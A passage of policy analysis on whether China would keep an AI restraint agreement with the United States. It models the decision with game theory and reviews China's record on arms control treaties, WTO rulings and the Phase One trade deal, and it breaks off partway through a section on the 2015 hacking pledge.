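The American decision can be written as one inequality. An agreement is better than racing if

(1 − q)A + q[dD + (1 − d)C] > R

The terms mean:

- q is the chance that China joins and then cheats.
- d is the chance of timely detection if it does.
- A is the value to the United States of mutual compliance.
- D is the value if China cheats and the United States finds out in time.
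- C is the value if China cheats and the United States finds out too late or never.
- R is the value of racing without an agreement.

The left side is the average result of signing, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For illustration, let A be 100, D be 30 and C be 0. With a d of 0.8, Chinese cheating leaves the United States with 24 on average (0.8 times 30), so the agreement is worth 100 − 76q. If the race is worth 40, signing is better than racing when q is below about 0.79. The table gives this limit for two views of the race and two levels of detection.

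| Highest acceptable chance of cheating | Race worth 40 | Race worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of timely detection | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 20% chance of timely detection | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Someone who values the race at 40 should sign even if China will probably cheat and inspectors will probably miss it. Someone who values it at 80 should refuse if the chance of cheating is much above 25%, even with good inspectors, and perfect detection would raise that limit only to 29%. The value someone places on the race therefore matters more here than how good the inspectors are.

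The example somewhat exaggerates this by keeping D at 30 in both columns. If the race is worth 80, the United States might lose little by pausing, provided it caught China early and resumed work. With D at 70, the limits in the right-hand column become 0.45 and 0.23. Detection then matters more, though the view of the race still matters most.

Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Beijing "intends to cheat" amounts to setting q at or near 1. The agreement is then worth between C and D. If catching China late leaves the United States worse off than racing from the start, no inspections can make the treaty better than racing. The defection argument is valid in this form, but it requires either near-certainty that China would cheat or a fairly favorable view of the race.

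### What the race is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest of these race models, shows how competition can make R small. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice sets the chance of disaster. If two teams think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, skill and risk-taking are equally important, and nobody knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams that mind losing only half as much, it is zero.

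When those two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to about 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners. If the same is true of states, inspections could make a later race more dangerous by showing each country how close the other was. This model helps to estimate R but not whether a treaty would hold, because its teams cannot agree to stop.

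A race might also lead to war before anyone builds superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. That risk would lower R even for someone confident that American labs could control their systems.

A strong chance of winning raises R. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, values an equal treaty at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. It suggests 1.5 as a reasonable value for winning. On those figures, a country with a 50 percent chance of winning prefers the treaty even if the race carries no risk of catastrophe, but a country with an 80 percent chance prefers the treaty only if it thinks that risk is above about 17 percent. The country that is behind could offer the leader concessions to make up the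 difference.

In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe also depends heavily on what follows an agreement. Gan assumes a 75 percent risk for a single program at full speed. The risk is 80 percent if both countries race and 27 percent if both first pause for a year and do safety research. A two-year pause cuts it to 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes safely. If the other country still builds its own system, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent. A pause with no plan for what comes after it could therefore be little safer than a race.

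### When China would comply

China's own decision depends on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose complying is worth 60 to Beijing, cheating undetected is worth 100 and getting caught is worth 20. If the United States has a probability d of catching the cheating in time, cheating is worth 100 − 80d on average. That is no more than 60 if d is at least 0.5, so China does as well or better by complying if the United States has at least an even chance of catching it in time.

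The required chance of detection, d, equals what China gains from undetected cheating (40) divided by what it loses by being caught instead of going undetected (80). A weak American response would raise the requirement. If getting caught still left China with 50, d would have to be 0.8. Fear of AI would lower the requirement. If Chinese leaders worried enough about loss of control to value undetected cheating at only 70, d would only have to be 0.2. If they valued it below 60, they would comply even without inspectors, as in a stag hunt. The answer therefore depends in large part on how Beijing sees these dangers.

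Gan gets an even lower figure from the same reasoning. In his example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, even though the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. But a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. An American government unsure of China's payoffs would want a much higher chance of detection than the minimum.

China's condition also affects how to interpret the American one, because q depends on d. With the payoffs above, if d is 0.8, China complies and the treaty is worth close to 100 to the United States. If d is 0.2, China cheats and the treaty is worth 6. Better detection barely changed the limits in the table, but it can determine whether q is above or below the limit.

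The probability that China will cheat therefore depends on the treaty as well as on China. A government that broke a treaty without inspections, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, might keep a treaty if it expected to be caught breaking it. A government's past conduct is still evidence of what it values and what it thinks it can get away with.

A more realistic American estimate would allow for different kinds of Chinese leadership. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Beijing has the payoffs above and a 20 percent chance that it would cheat whatever the value of d. If d is 0.6, only the second kind of leadership cheats, so q is 0.2 and the treaty is worth about 84 to the United States, slightly more than the 80 it would get from a race. If d falls to 0.4, both kinds cheat and the treaty is worth 12.

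Complying is worth 60 to China if it trusts the United States to comply too. If suspicion of secret American work cut that value to 40, the required d would rise to 0.75. Inspectors in American data centers could therefore make China more likely to comply.

The chance of timely detection can also fall while an agreement is in force. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up sooner. A follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it began cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 if after two. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

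Faster detection costs more, and eventually the cost exceeds what the countries gain by cooperating. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the trend holds as long as compute keeps growing. A treaty that also limited new chips would slow that trend.

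### A prize that can be won only once

The analysis so far assumes that each country chooses only once. Real governments deal with each other for decades, so a cheater can lose the benefits of later cooperation. For this reason, Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then check the other's conduct at every step, and neither loses much if the other cheats. For example, Washington and Beijing could start with testing standards and move to a short pacing deal only if those went well.

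Superintelligence could undermine this strategy. If the first country to build it gains lasting dominance, nobody will be able to punish that country afterward. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says that falling months behind "could mean being permanently left behind." Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so its rivals still have time to deter it, but thinks that building a superintelligence and using it would be the same act.

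Abraham and colleagues include this problem in a second version of their model, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Suppose that when AGI arrives, accelerating while a rival holds back is worth 10 points more than restraint. With a 10 percent chance of arrival each round, restraint holds if it is worth about 1.1 points more than accelerating in each round before then. With a 50 percent chance, it has to be worth 10 points more.

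Restraint may not be more profitable even before AGI arrives, because better AI models attract customers. In the repeated-game model, the threat of retaliation can offset this, but only while AGI seems far enough away for future rounds to matter. Cooperation is therefore easiest to sustain early, when governments may see the least need for it.

Jervis notes that a country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of defecting out of fear. Opponents of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb thought the American margin was wide enough for the United States to wait, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. An AI agreement with China raises the same question of whether the American lead is wide enough for the United States to survive being cheated.

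### What the numbers leave out

The payoffs are the weakest part of all these models. No one knows the chance of losing control of superintelligence, and each government acts on its own guess about that chance and about the other's intentions. Those guesses can be wrong in either direction. Jervis blames failures of empathy for arms races between countries that each wanted only security, but he also writes that Britain was too ready to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

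Greater fear of a race doesn't always make cooperation easier. If both countries come to see a mutual race as even worse than being cheated, they are in what game theorists call a game of Chicken. Each may then threaten to race, hoping the other will back down. An agreement could fail because each side left it, expecting the other to be too frightened to do the same.

The models also treat cheating as all or nothing. A real government might refuse one inspection or run a small forbidden experiment, and inspectors might accuse a country that had done nothing wrong. A false alarm could end a treaty that both sides were keeping, a risk that the American condition omits. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues more broadly that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both usually inadequate models of conflict between states.

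A mismatch in beliefs may be the most serious problem for supporters of a treaty. If American leaders feared loss of control of AI and Chinese leaders did not, the United States would be in a stag hunt while China was in a prisoner's dilemma. The United States would want to comply as long as China complied, but China would want to cheat even if the United States complied. China would then comply only if cheating had a good chance of being detected and Beijing feared the response.

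## Has China kept its arms control commitments?

No past treaty closely resembles an AI restraint agreement, but China's arms control record is the best evidence of how it treats promises that limit its military power. That record includes both broken promises and refusals to commit. A secret treaty violation would suggest that China might also cheat on an AI agreement, but a refusal to sign a treaty suggests only that it might not join one.

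Most of the accusations come from the US State Department, which reports to Congress each year on whether other countries keep their arms control commitments. In *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (U.S. State Department, 2025), which covers 2024, the department uses "violation" only when it has determined that a country broke a legally binding agreement. It reports a "concern" when it has reason to think a country may have broken a commitment but the facts or the law are uncertain. The main report lists concerns about China but no violations.

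| China's commitment | Legal status | US finding for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Binding since 1992 | No finding on China |
| Missile export pledges | Political promises | No finding on China |
| Nuclear testing moratorium | Political promise | "Remains concerned," but no new issues |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Binding since 1997 | Covered in a separate report |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Binding since 1984 | Concern about toxin research; too little information about an old weapons program |

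The lack of a finding does not prove that China complied, since officials may put some findings in classified annexes, and the report covers little of earlier decades. Critics have also thought that the department was too quick to accuse. FAS's *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* argued that the 2020 edition offered little evidence for its charges.

### Nuclear help to Pakistan

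The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear powers, including China, and forbids them to help any other country build nuclear weapons. They may export nuclear material and specialized equipment only if international inspectors can check that the buyer uses them peacefully. China criticized the treaty as discriminatory for two decades before joining in March 1992.

China did the most damage to nonproliferation before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In the early 1980s, American officials concluded that China had given Pakistan a design for a uranium bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment program, later wrote that China had also supplied 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. The Washington Post published his account in 2009. Libya, one of Khan's customers, had already handed over bomb drawings with Chinese text.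 China denies having helped Pakistan get the bomb.

China had not joined the treaty, so this help did not violate it. But in January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. If the American account is right, his statement was at least misleading.

The main accusation from after 1992 concerns ring magnets, which hold up the spinning cylinders in uranium enrichment centrifuges. In 1994 and 1995 a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 of them, for roughly $70,000, to Khan's laboratory at Kahuta, which was closed to inspectors. The sale is hard to reconcile with the treaty's rule on specialized equipment. The Clinton administration said that Chinese leaders denied knowing about it. The administration also said it had no evidence that China's government had deliberately helped Pakistan's weapons program, and it imposed no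 sanctions. In May 1996 China publicly promised not to assist any nuclear facility that inspectors could not visit.

China then tightened its rules. In 1997 it issued nuclear export regulations and promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and in 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules. The group's rules bar reactor sales to countries that keep some of their nuclear sites closed to inspectors, as Pakistan does. China kept building reactors in Pakistan, saying it had agreed to do so before joining, which other members disputed. Inspectors do have access to those reactors.

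China's leaders cheated if they knew about the magnet sale, but the excuse that they didn't know is also awkward for supporters of an AI agreement, because it means a state company was able to sell centrifuge parts without their noticing. A Chinese AI lab that evaded a treaty without Beijing's permission would put the United States at the same disadvantage as one acting on orders, although Beijing would have a reason to help stop the unauthorized lab.

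### Missile pledges and the M-11

China made less formal promises about missile exports and kept them less well. In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. China was not a member, but in November 1991 it told Secretary of State James Baker that it would follow the regime's guidelines if the United States lifted sanctions imposed earlier that year over missile sales to Pakistan. China confirmed this in writing in February 1992, and the United States lifted the sanctions the next month.

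The dispute that followed was about the M-11, a mobile missile with an advertised range just under the 300-kilometer limit. American analysts thought it could fly farther with a lighter warhead. Late in 1992, American newspapers reported that China had shipped M-11s to Pakistan. In August 1993, the Clinton administration concluded that China had transferred M-11 technology and imposed new sanctions. China denied breaking its promise and threatened to abandon it.

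In an October 1994 settlement with the United States, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometers, regardless of their advertised range. The United States lifted its sanctions again.

By then, American intelligence agencies believed that Pakistan had more than 30 complete M-11s. A formal finding that it did would have required much heavier sanctions under American law, and the administration kept saying that the evidence was not strong enough. The agencies did not say publicly that Pakistan had the missiles until 1999. In November 2000, China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and the United States waived sanctions for past sales. Less than a year later, the United States sanctioned a Chinese company for sending missile parts to Pakistan. China published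 missile export rules in 2002.

This is the clearest case of China breaking an arms control promise. The United States had strong suspicions within months but took seven years to state them openly, so better detection would not have helped much. An AI agreement could have the same weakness, because a president might keep asking for more proof if declaring that China had cheated required ending a valuable deal.

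China also accused the United States of breaking a promise. In 1982 the United States had said it would gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, but in September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to the island. Many analysts think China shipped the missiles partly in retaliation. That does not excuse the shipments, but it suggests that a crisis over Taiwan could also lead China to break an AI agreement it had meant to keep.

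China's conduct has improved. The Washington Times (2026) reported a May 2026 finding by the Congressional Research Service that the government had stopped its direct involvement in nuclear proliferation and in transfers of complete missile systems. But Chinese companies kept selling related goods to Russia, North Korea and Iran. Rosa Hernández and Quinn (2022), in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, mention three entities in China that the United States sanctioned in 2021 over goods that could help Iran, North Korea and Syria build missiles. It is hard to tell from outside whether Beijing can't stop this trade or doesn't try very hard.

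### The test ban and Lop Nur

The nuclear test ban is a closer precedent for a limit on AI, because China agreed to stop testing while it was behind. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, however small. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the ban preserved a large American lead in knowledge of how warheads behave. China kept testing during the negotiations. It exploded its last announced device on July 29, 1996, declared a moratorium the next day and signed the treaty in September.

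Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force. China therefore has only a signatory's general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, along with its political promise not to test nuclear weapons.

American suspicions center on Lop Nur, China's test site in the western region of Xinjiang. In 2019 the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but it did not conclude that China had violated the treaty (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). In 2020 the department complained about digging at the site and gaps in data from monitoring stations in China. The treaty's monitoring organization said the data flow had stopped in 2018 and resumed in August 2019. The 2025 compliance report identified no new issues.

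On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020, and was preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China broke its obligations as a signatory.

DiNanno also said that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity. The hot gas spreads out before it reaches the cavity walls, so the blast sends out weaker seismic waves than it would if rock closely surrounded the bomb. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang summarizes, decoupling in hard rock like that at Lop Nur can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 500-ton test would then look like one of about 13 to 25 tons.

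Eleven days later, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the Chinese site, about 450 miles away. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (Connecticut Public, 2026).

Outside experts were much less sure. The test ban organization confirmed that its network had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these were far below that. CTBTO (2026) stated that with this data alone, "it is not possible to assess the cause of these ..." The organization's estimated locations for the two events are almost 60 kilometers apart, which suggests how imprecise locating such faint signals is.

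NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found the signal independently. The signal's compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they often are after an explosion. But earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains that an underground cavity can collapse seconds after a blast, which could account for the two events, but two small earthquakes can also come close together.

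Small tremors are also common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for three days around the alleged test, using a method that compares new signals with the waveforms of known events. The search found 30 small events that the automatic process had flagged, 12 of them on June 22. Most occurred at times of day that suggested mining or other industry. No analyst had reviewed them, so some may not be real. If at least half are real, a single weak tremor is poor evidence of a nuclear test.

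*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive for or against the American claim. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government had confirmed the claim as of mid-February.

The State Department may know more than it has released. In New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, a former official who once held DiNanno's job argues that the assessment must rest on secret intelligence. That is plausible, since intercepted messages or a human source could provide evidence that seismometers can't. But people outside the government can't check such evidence, and the administration had a motive to make the charge. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis"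 with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before accusing China. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext for its own tests.

The public evidence does not show whether China tested. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only after it enters into force, which both countries are delaying.

If the test did happen, how much it helped China would depend on its size. The National Academies thought that explosions below 100 tons would be useful mainly for safety tests and for developing simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve and check more advanced designs. There is therefore a small range of tests that China could both hide and benefit from. The United States is trying to narrow that range. On September 30, 2026, it set off conventional explosives underground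 to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). It has also pressed China about suspected tests in confidential talks, which the Wall Street Journal revealed and Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) summarized.

AI inspectors could face the same ambiguity. The monitoring network recorded the tremors near Lop Nur in June 2020, but six years later the United States and China still disagree about whether China set off a nuclear explosion. An inspector might notice an unexplained load at a data center and be unable to prove that it was a forbidden training run. Unless a treaty gives inspectors a quick way to investigate further, governments could argue over such a clue without resolving what happened.

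### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the one major arms control treaty under which China has accepted frequent international inspections on its territory. China ratified it in 1997 and declared that it used to have facilities for making chemical weapons. Inspectors have since made several hundred visits to Chinese sites, many of which are ordinary chemical plants. The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no member has ever done so.

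American complaints about China's compliance with the chemical weapons treaty concern research. In 2021 the State Department said it could not certify that China had met its obligations, because Chinese scientists were studying toxins and drug-based agents that could have military uses. Bugos and Masterson (2021), in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, grouped China with Russia and Iran as countries that the department said were not fully complying with nuclear and chemical treaties. The next year, Rosa Hernández and Quinn listed Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria, but not China, as the countries that the department said had failed to uphold their chemical commitments. The United States raised Chinese interest in drug-based agents and toxins again at the treaty's annual conference in November 2024. Being unable to certify compliance is much weaker than finding a violation,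 and the department has not publicly accused China of keeping a chemical arsenal.

In the summer of 1993, the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, Saudi officials searched the ship with American experts present and found none. The United States refused to apologize, and Chinese officials still bring the case up. Some Chinese suppliers did sell to Iran's chemical weapons program, and in 1997 the United States sanctioned several Chinese people and companies for doing so, though it said it had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

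The suspicions about biological weapons are more serious. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. The State Department believes that China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and that it turned anthrax, plague, ricin and other agents into weapons. If so, China ran a forbidden program for several years after joining. China says it has never had an offensive program, and its yearly declarations under the convention have never mentioned one.

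Even so, the department's formal finding is only that it lacks enough information to determine whether China got rid of the program. It also reports that Chinese military medical institutions did research in 2024 on toxins and biotechnology "with potential BW applications," which "raises concern" about compliance. In the same report, it finds Russia and North Korea "in violation" and says both now have offensive programs.

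The convention has no inspectors, which is one reason the finding remains vague. A laboratory studying a toxin to treat poisoning does much of the same work as one developing it as a weapon. China has repeatedly called for talks on a verification system, which the United States rejected in 2001. Because those talks were unlikely to succeed, China could propose them with little risk of having to open its own laboratories.

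China admitted to a past chemical weapons program in its declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections. It has denied ever having a biological weapons program in its declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which doesn't. The prospect of inspections may explain the difference, but the American estimate that China had a biological program could also be wrong.

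### Limits that China has refused

No treaty caps the number of China's warheads, though critics often list its nuclear buildup among its broken promises. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. In 2020 the Pentagon put the figure in the low 200s. In December 2025 it said that China had slowed production over the past year but was still on track to have 1,000 by 2030, according to RSN's *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse*.

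China refuses to negotiate a limit on its nuclear warheads because the United States and Russia each have several times as many. Ambassador Shen Jian called the demand for three-way talks "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible," according to the Associated Press article *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first.

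China has been reluctant even to discuss arms control. Chinese and American officials held a rare round of consultations in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. It did agree later that year to a statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2025, China published its fullest account of its nuclear policy in about 20 years. In it, China repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first but explained little about its nuclear buildup, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). When Trump raised "denuclearization" with Xi in May 2026, China made no commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

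The Non-Proliferation Treaty does commit China, like all its members, to negotiate in good faith toward ending the nuclear arms race. China is doing little to honor that commitment by tripling its arsenal and suspending arms control talks. But the commitment has no numbers or deadlines, and most countries without nuclear weapons say that the United States and Russia are breaking it too.

The refusals are more consistent with McGuire's expectation that Beijing would resist real limits than with Dodge and Hochberg's view that China would be eager to sign and then cheat. If China had wanted a treaty to constrain the United States while it built weapons in secret, warhead talks would have been an obvious opportunity. Instead, it has turned them down and built hundreds of missile silos in the open desert, where private researchers found them on commercial satellite images in 2021.

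### Pressure, interest or belief

China belonged to few arms control agreements in the early 1980s and to most of them by the early 2000s. Scholars disagree about why, and their explanations have different implications for an AI agreement.

Evan Medeiros, who later ran Asia policy on President Obama's National Security Council, gives American pressure and incentives much of the credit for limiting China's nuclear and missile exports in his 2007 book *Reluctant Restraint*. They worked better on nuclear exports than on missiles. A 1985 agreement would have let American companies sell reactors to China, but it could not take effect until a president certified that China was not spreading nuclear weapons. China promised to start no new nuclear projects in Iran and issued its export rules in 1997, and President Clinton certified this in January 1998. Chinese leaders were also coming to see the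 spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to China itself. They were never as worried about missiles, and they resented American criticism of their missile sales while the United States was arming Taiwan.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, asked in the 1996 article *Learning Versus Adaptation* whether Chinese leaders had changed their beliefs about arms control or only their tactics. A government learns, in this sense, if it comes to believe that arms control can make it safer. It adapts if it still thinks that security comes from its own military strength but now sees an advantage in joining agreements or a disadvantage in staying out. Johnston concluded that China had mostly adapted. It joined agreements that required it to give up little, partly to avoid looking like an obstacle, although a growing group of Chinese arms control specialists had begun to change their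 beliefs.

China signed the test ban a few months later, and gave something up by doing so. In *Social States* (2008), Johnston argues that threats and rewards don't explain the decision well, because nobody offered China much for signing or threatened to punish it for refusing. In his account, China cared about its standing as a responsible power and did not want to be isolated, above all from developing countries that supported the ban.

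China still seems to value that reputation. *Holding the line* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, celebrated 30 years of the testing moratorium as proof of China's "restraint, reliability, and responsibility." Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, told Newsday that real test explosions would badly damage China's image as a responsible nuclear power. But concern for reputation deters only cheating that others can prove, and it can also lead a government to hide what it has done.

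George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries mostly keep their treaties because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. Much of China's good record seems to fit this pattern. For example, it gave up chemical weapons, which are of little use to a nuclear power. The test ban is harder to dismiss this way, though China had just finished a series of tests when it signed.

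None of these accounts depends on Chinese leaders being especially honest or dishonest. If Medeiros is right, China would keep an AI agreement for as long as the United States could reward it for doing so or punish it for cheating. Washington has less to offer now than in the 1990s, when China badly wanted American technology and markets, but access to advanced AI chips might be an incentive, as reactors once were. If Johnston is right about the test ban, China's compliance would also depend partly on whether most other countries supported the agreement. Adaptation alone could sustain an agreement, but the agreement would become fragile whenever the incentives changed.

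### What the record predicts

An AI restraint agreement would require both countries to limit frontier AI, which each thinks may decide its future power, and it would probably need inspectors. China has never been party to an arms control agreement that restricted something it valued highly and also had inspections in practice. The chemical convention has inspectors but bans weapons that China hardly needed. The test ban limits something valuable, but its on-site inspections have never begun. China broke its missile pledges, which required it to give up valued sales and had no inspectors.

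China has behaved worst when its promises were vague, unverified and required it to give up a lot. It has behaved better when treaties were precise, widely supported and subject to inspection. This fits the idea that verification deters cheating. But the one treaty with many inspections also required China to give up little, so the record cannot show whether China complied because of the inspectors or because it had little reason to cheat.

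The cases are also too few to support much confidence either way. A count generous to China would treat the chemical convention and the testing moratorium as two kept promises that required sacrifice. But if China cheated on half of such agreements, it would still keep two in a row a quarter of the time. The clearest cases against China, the M-11 and ring magnet transfers, date from the 1990s, when it was much poorer and had weaker export controls.

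This record does not justify Dodge and Hochberg's certainty that China would cheat. China ended its direct nuclear assistance and its sales of complete missiles, and nobody has publicly proved that it has conducted a nuclear test since 1996. But the record also gives an American president no good reason to rely on an unverified Chinese promise about something as valuable as frontier AI.

Informal nuclear talks between the United States and China may provide new evidence. This year China suggested that the two countries visit each other's nuclear facilities, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), which cites CNN. The talks have produced no agreement. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reports that the two sides have even discussed visits to test sites, but it describes the idea as a way to build trust, separate from any limit on China's arsenal.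 A guided tour would be much less rigorous than an inspection. But if American experts could choose where to look at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, that would be better evidence of whether China might open its data centers than anything it did in the 1990s.

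## Has China kept its trade, cyber and environmental commitments?

Dodge and Hochberg cite China's trade record when they predict that it would cheat on an AI treaty. There is also more data on trade, computer intrusions and air pollution than on secret weapons programs, so it is easier to check whether China kept its promises in those areas.

### World Trade Organization rulings

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules and judges disputes about them, in December 2001. It promised to lower its tariffs, open protected industries and stop making foreign investors hand over technology. It cut its average tariff from about 15 percent to under 10 percent, keeping a promise that anyone could check. Foreign companies kept complaining for years that they were pressured to share technology, which is much harder to prove.

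A World Trade Organization (WTO) member that believes another has broken the rules can bring a case before a panel. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can seek permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. James Bacchus, a former WTO judge, and two colleagues at the Cato Institute reviewed 27 matters that other members had raised against China by 2018. China had opened its market at least somewhat in 21 of the 22 matters that were finished. The complaining country had not pursued the other one.

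Critics answer that China complies with trade rulings on paper but keeps the policies behind them. In 2014 the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against Chinese export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China scrapped the quotas in January 2015 but kept tight state control over how much its mines produced. In April 2025, during a tariff war, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. A 2012 ruling went against Chinese rules that favored UnionPay, a Chinese bank card network. China was supposed to comply by July 2013, but no American network got a license to process payments in yuan until 2020, by which time most Chinese shoppers were paying by phone.

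WTO rulings also carry no penalty for past conduct. China kept its rare earth quotas for almost three years after the complaint, and when it lost, it only had to remove them. If an AI treaty's process were that slow, a country that cheated could finish the prohibited work before anyone ruled on the case.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has accused China of "violating, disregarding and evading WTO rules," according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. USTR (2025) complained that China still had a state-directed economy after 23 years of WTO membership. Yet in another report, also summarized by the firm, USTR blamed most of the harm on that economic system rather than on China's "periodic non-compliance with existing WTO rules." If so, the larger problem was that the rules did not forbid much of what China wanted to do. An AI treaty that capped chips but ignored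 better training methods could similarly disappoint Washington even if China complied.

The United States has a mixed record too. In August 2023 a WTO panel ruled against tariffs that China had imposed in retaliation for American steel tariffs, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. China appealed to a court that cannot hear cases because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges. The United States had appealed to the same court after losing the case about its steel tariffs. When another panel ruled for China over American energy tax credits in January 2026, USTR (2026) replied that the WTO's rules were inadequate. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, now publishes its own annual report on American violations.

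### The Phase One purchases

In the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than at 2017 levels. The Wire China (2022) put the total commitment at $502.4 billion and China's actual purchases at $288.8 billion, or 57 percent. Two years of purchases at the 2017 level would have totaled $302.4 billion, almost $14 billion more than China bought.

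The shortfall varied widely by product. China reached 83 percent of its target for farm goods, according to Andrew Mullen of the South China Morning Post. It reached only 39 percent for cars and 18 percent for aircraft, according to GTR's *New data reveals failure of US-China phase one trade pact*. Chinese airlines had little use for new planes during the pandemic, and China had grounded Boeing's best-selling model before the deal.

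Chad Bown, a Peterson Institute economist who tracked the purchases, concluded in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022) that governments should not make deals that a pandemic or recession can make impossible to keep. In May 2026 he told Semafor that the targets had been "completely unrealistic." Beijing agreed to them anyway, which is a reason to distrust any Chinese promise that looks too generous. China did better on promises to change its rules. By October 2020, American officials said it had made at least 50 of the 57 changes it had promised to its farm trade rules.

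China's breach was easy to detect because both governments publish monthly trade figures, but the United States lacked a good response. It could have raised tariffs, but as GTR notes, most of Trump's earlier tariffs were still in force, so China already faced much of the penalty for breaking the deal. Washington did not open a formal investigation until October 2025, almost four years after the deadline.

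### The pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the hacking of trade secrets to help its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, including the recent theft of about 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials blamed on China. Xi made the promise a few weeks after newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking.

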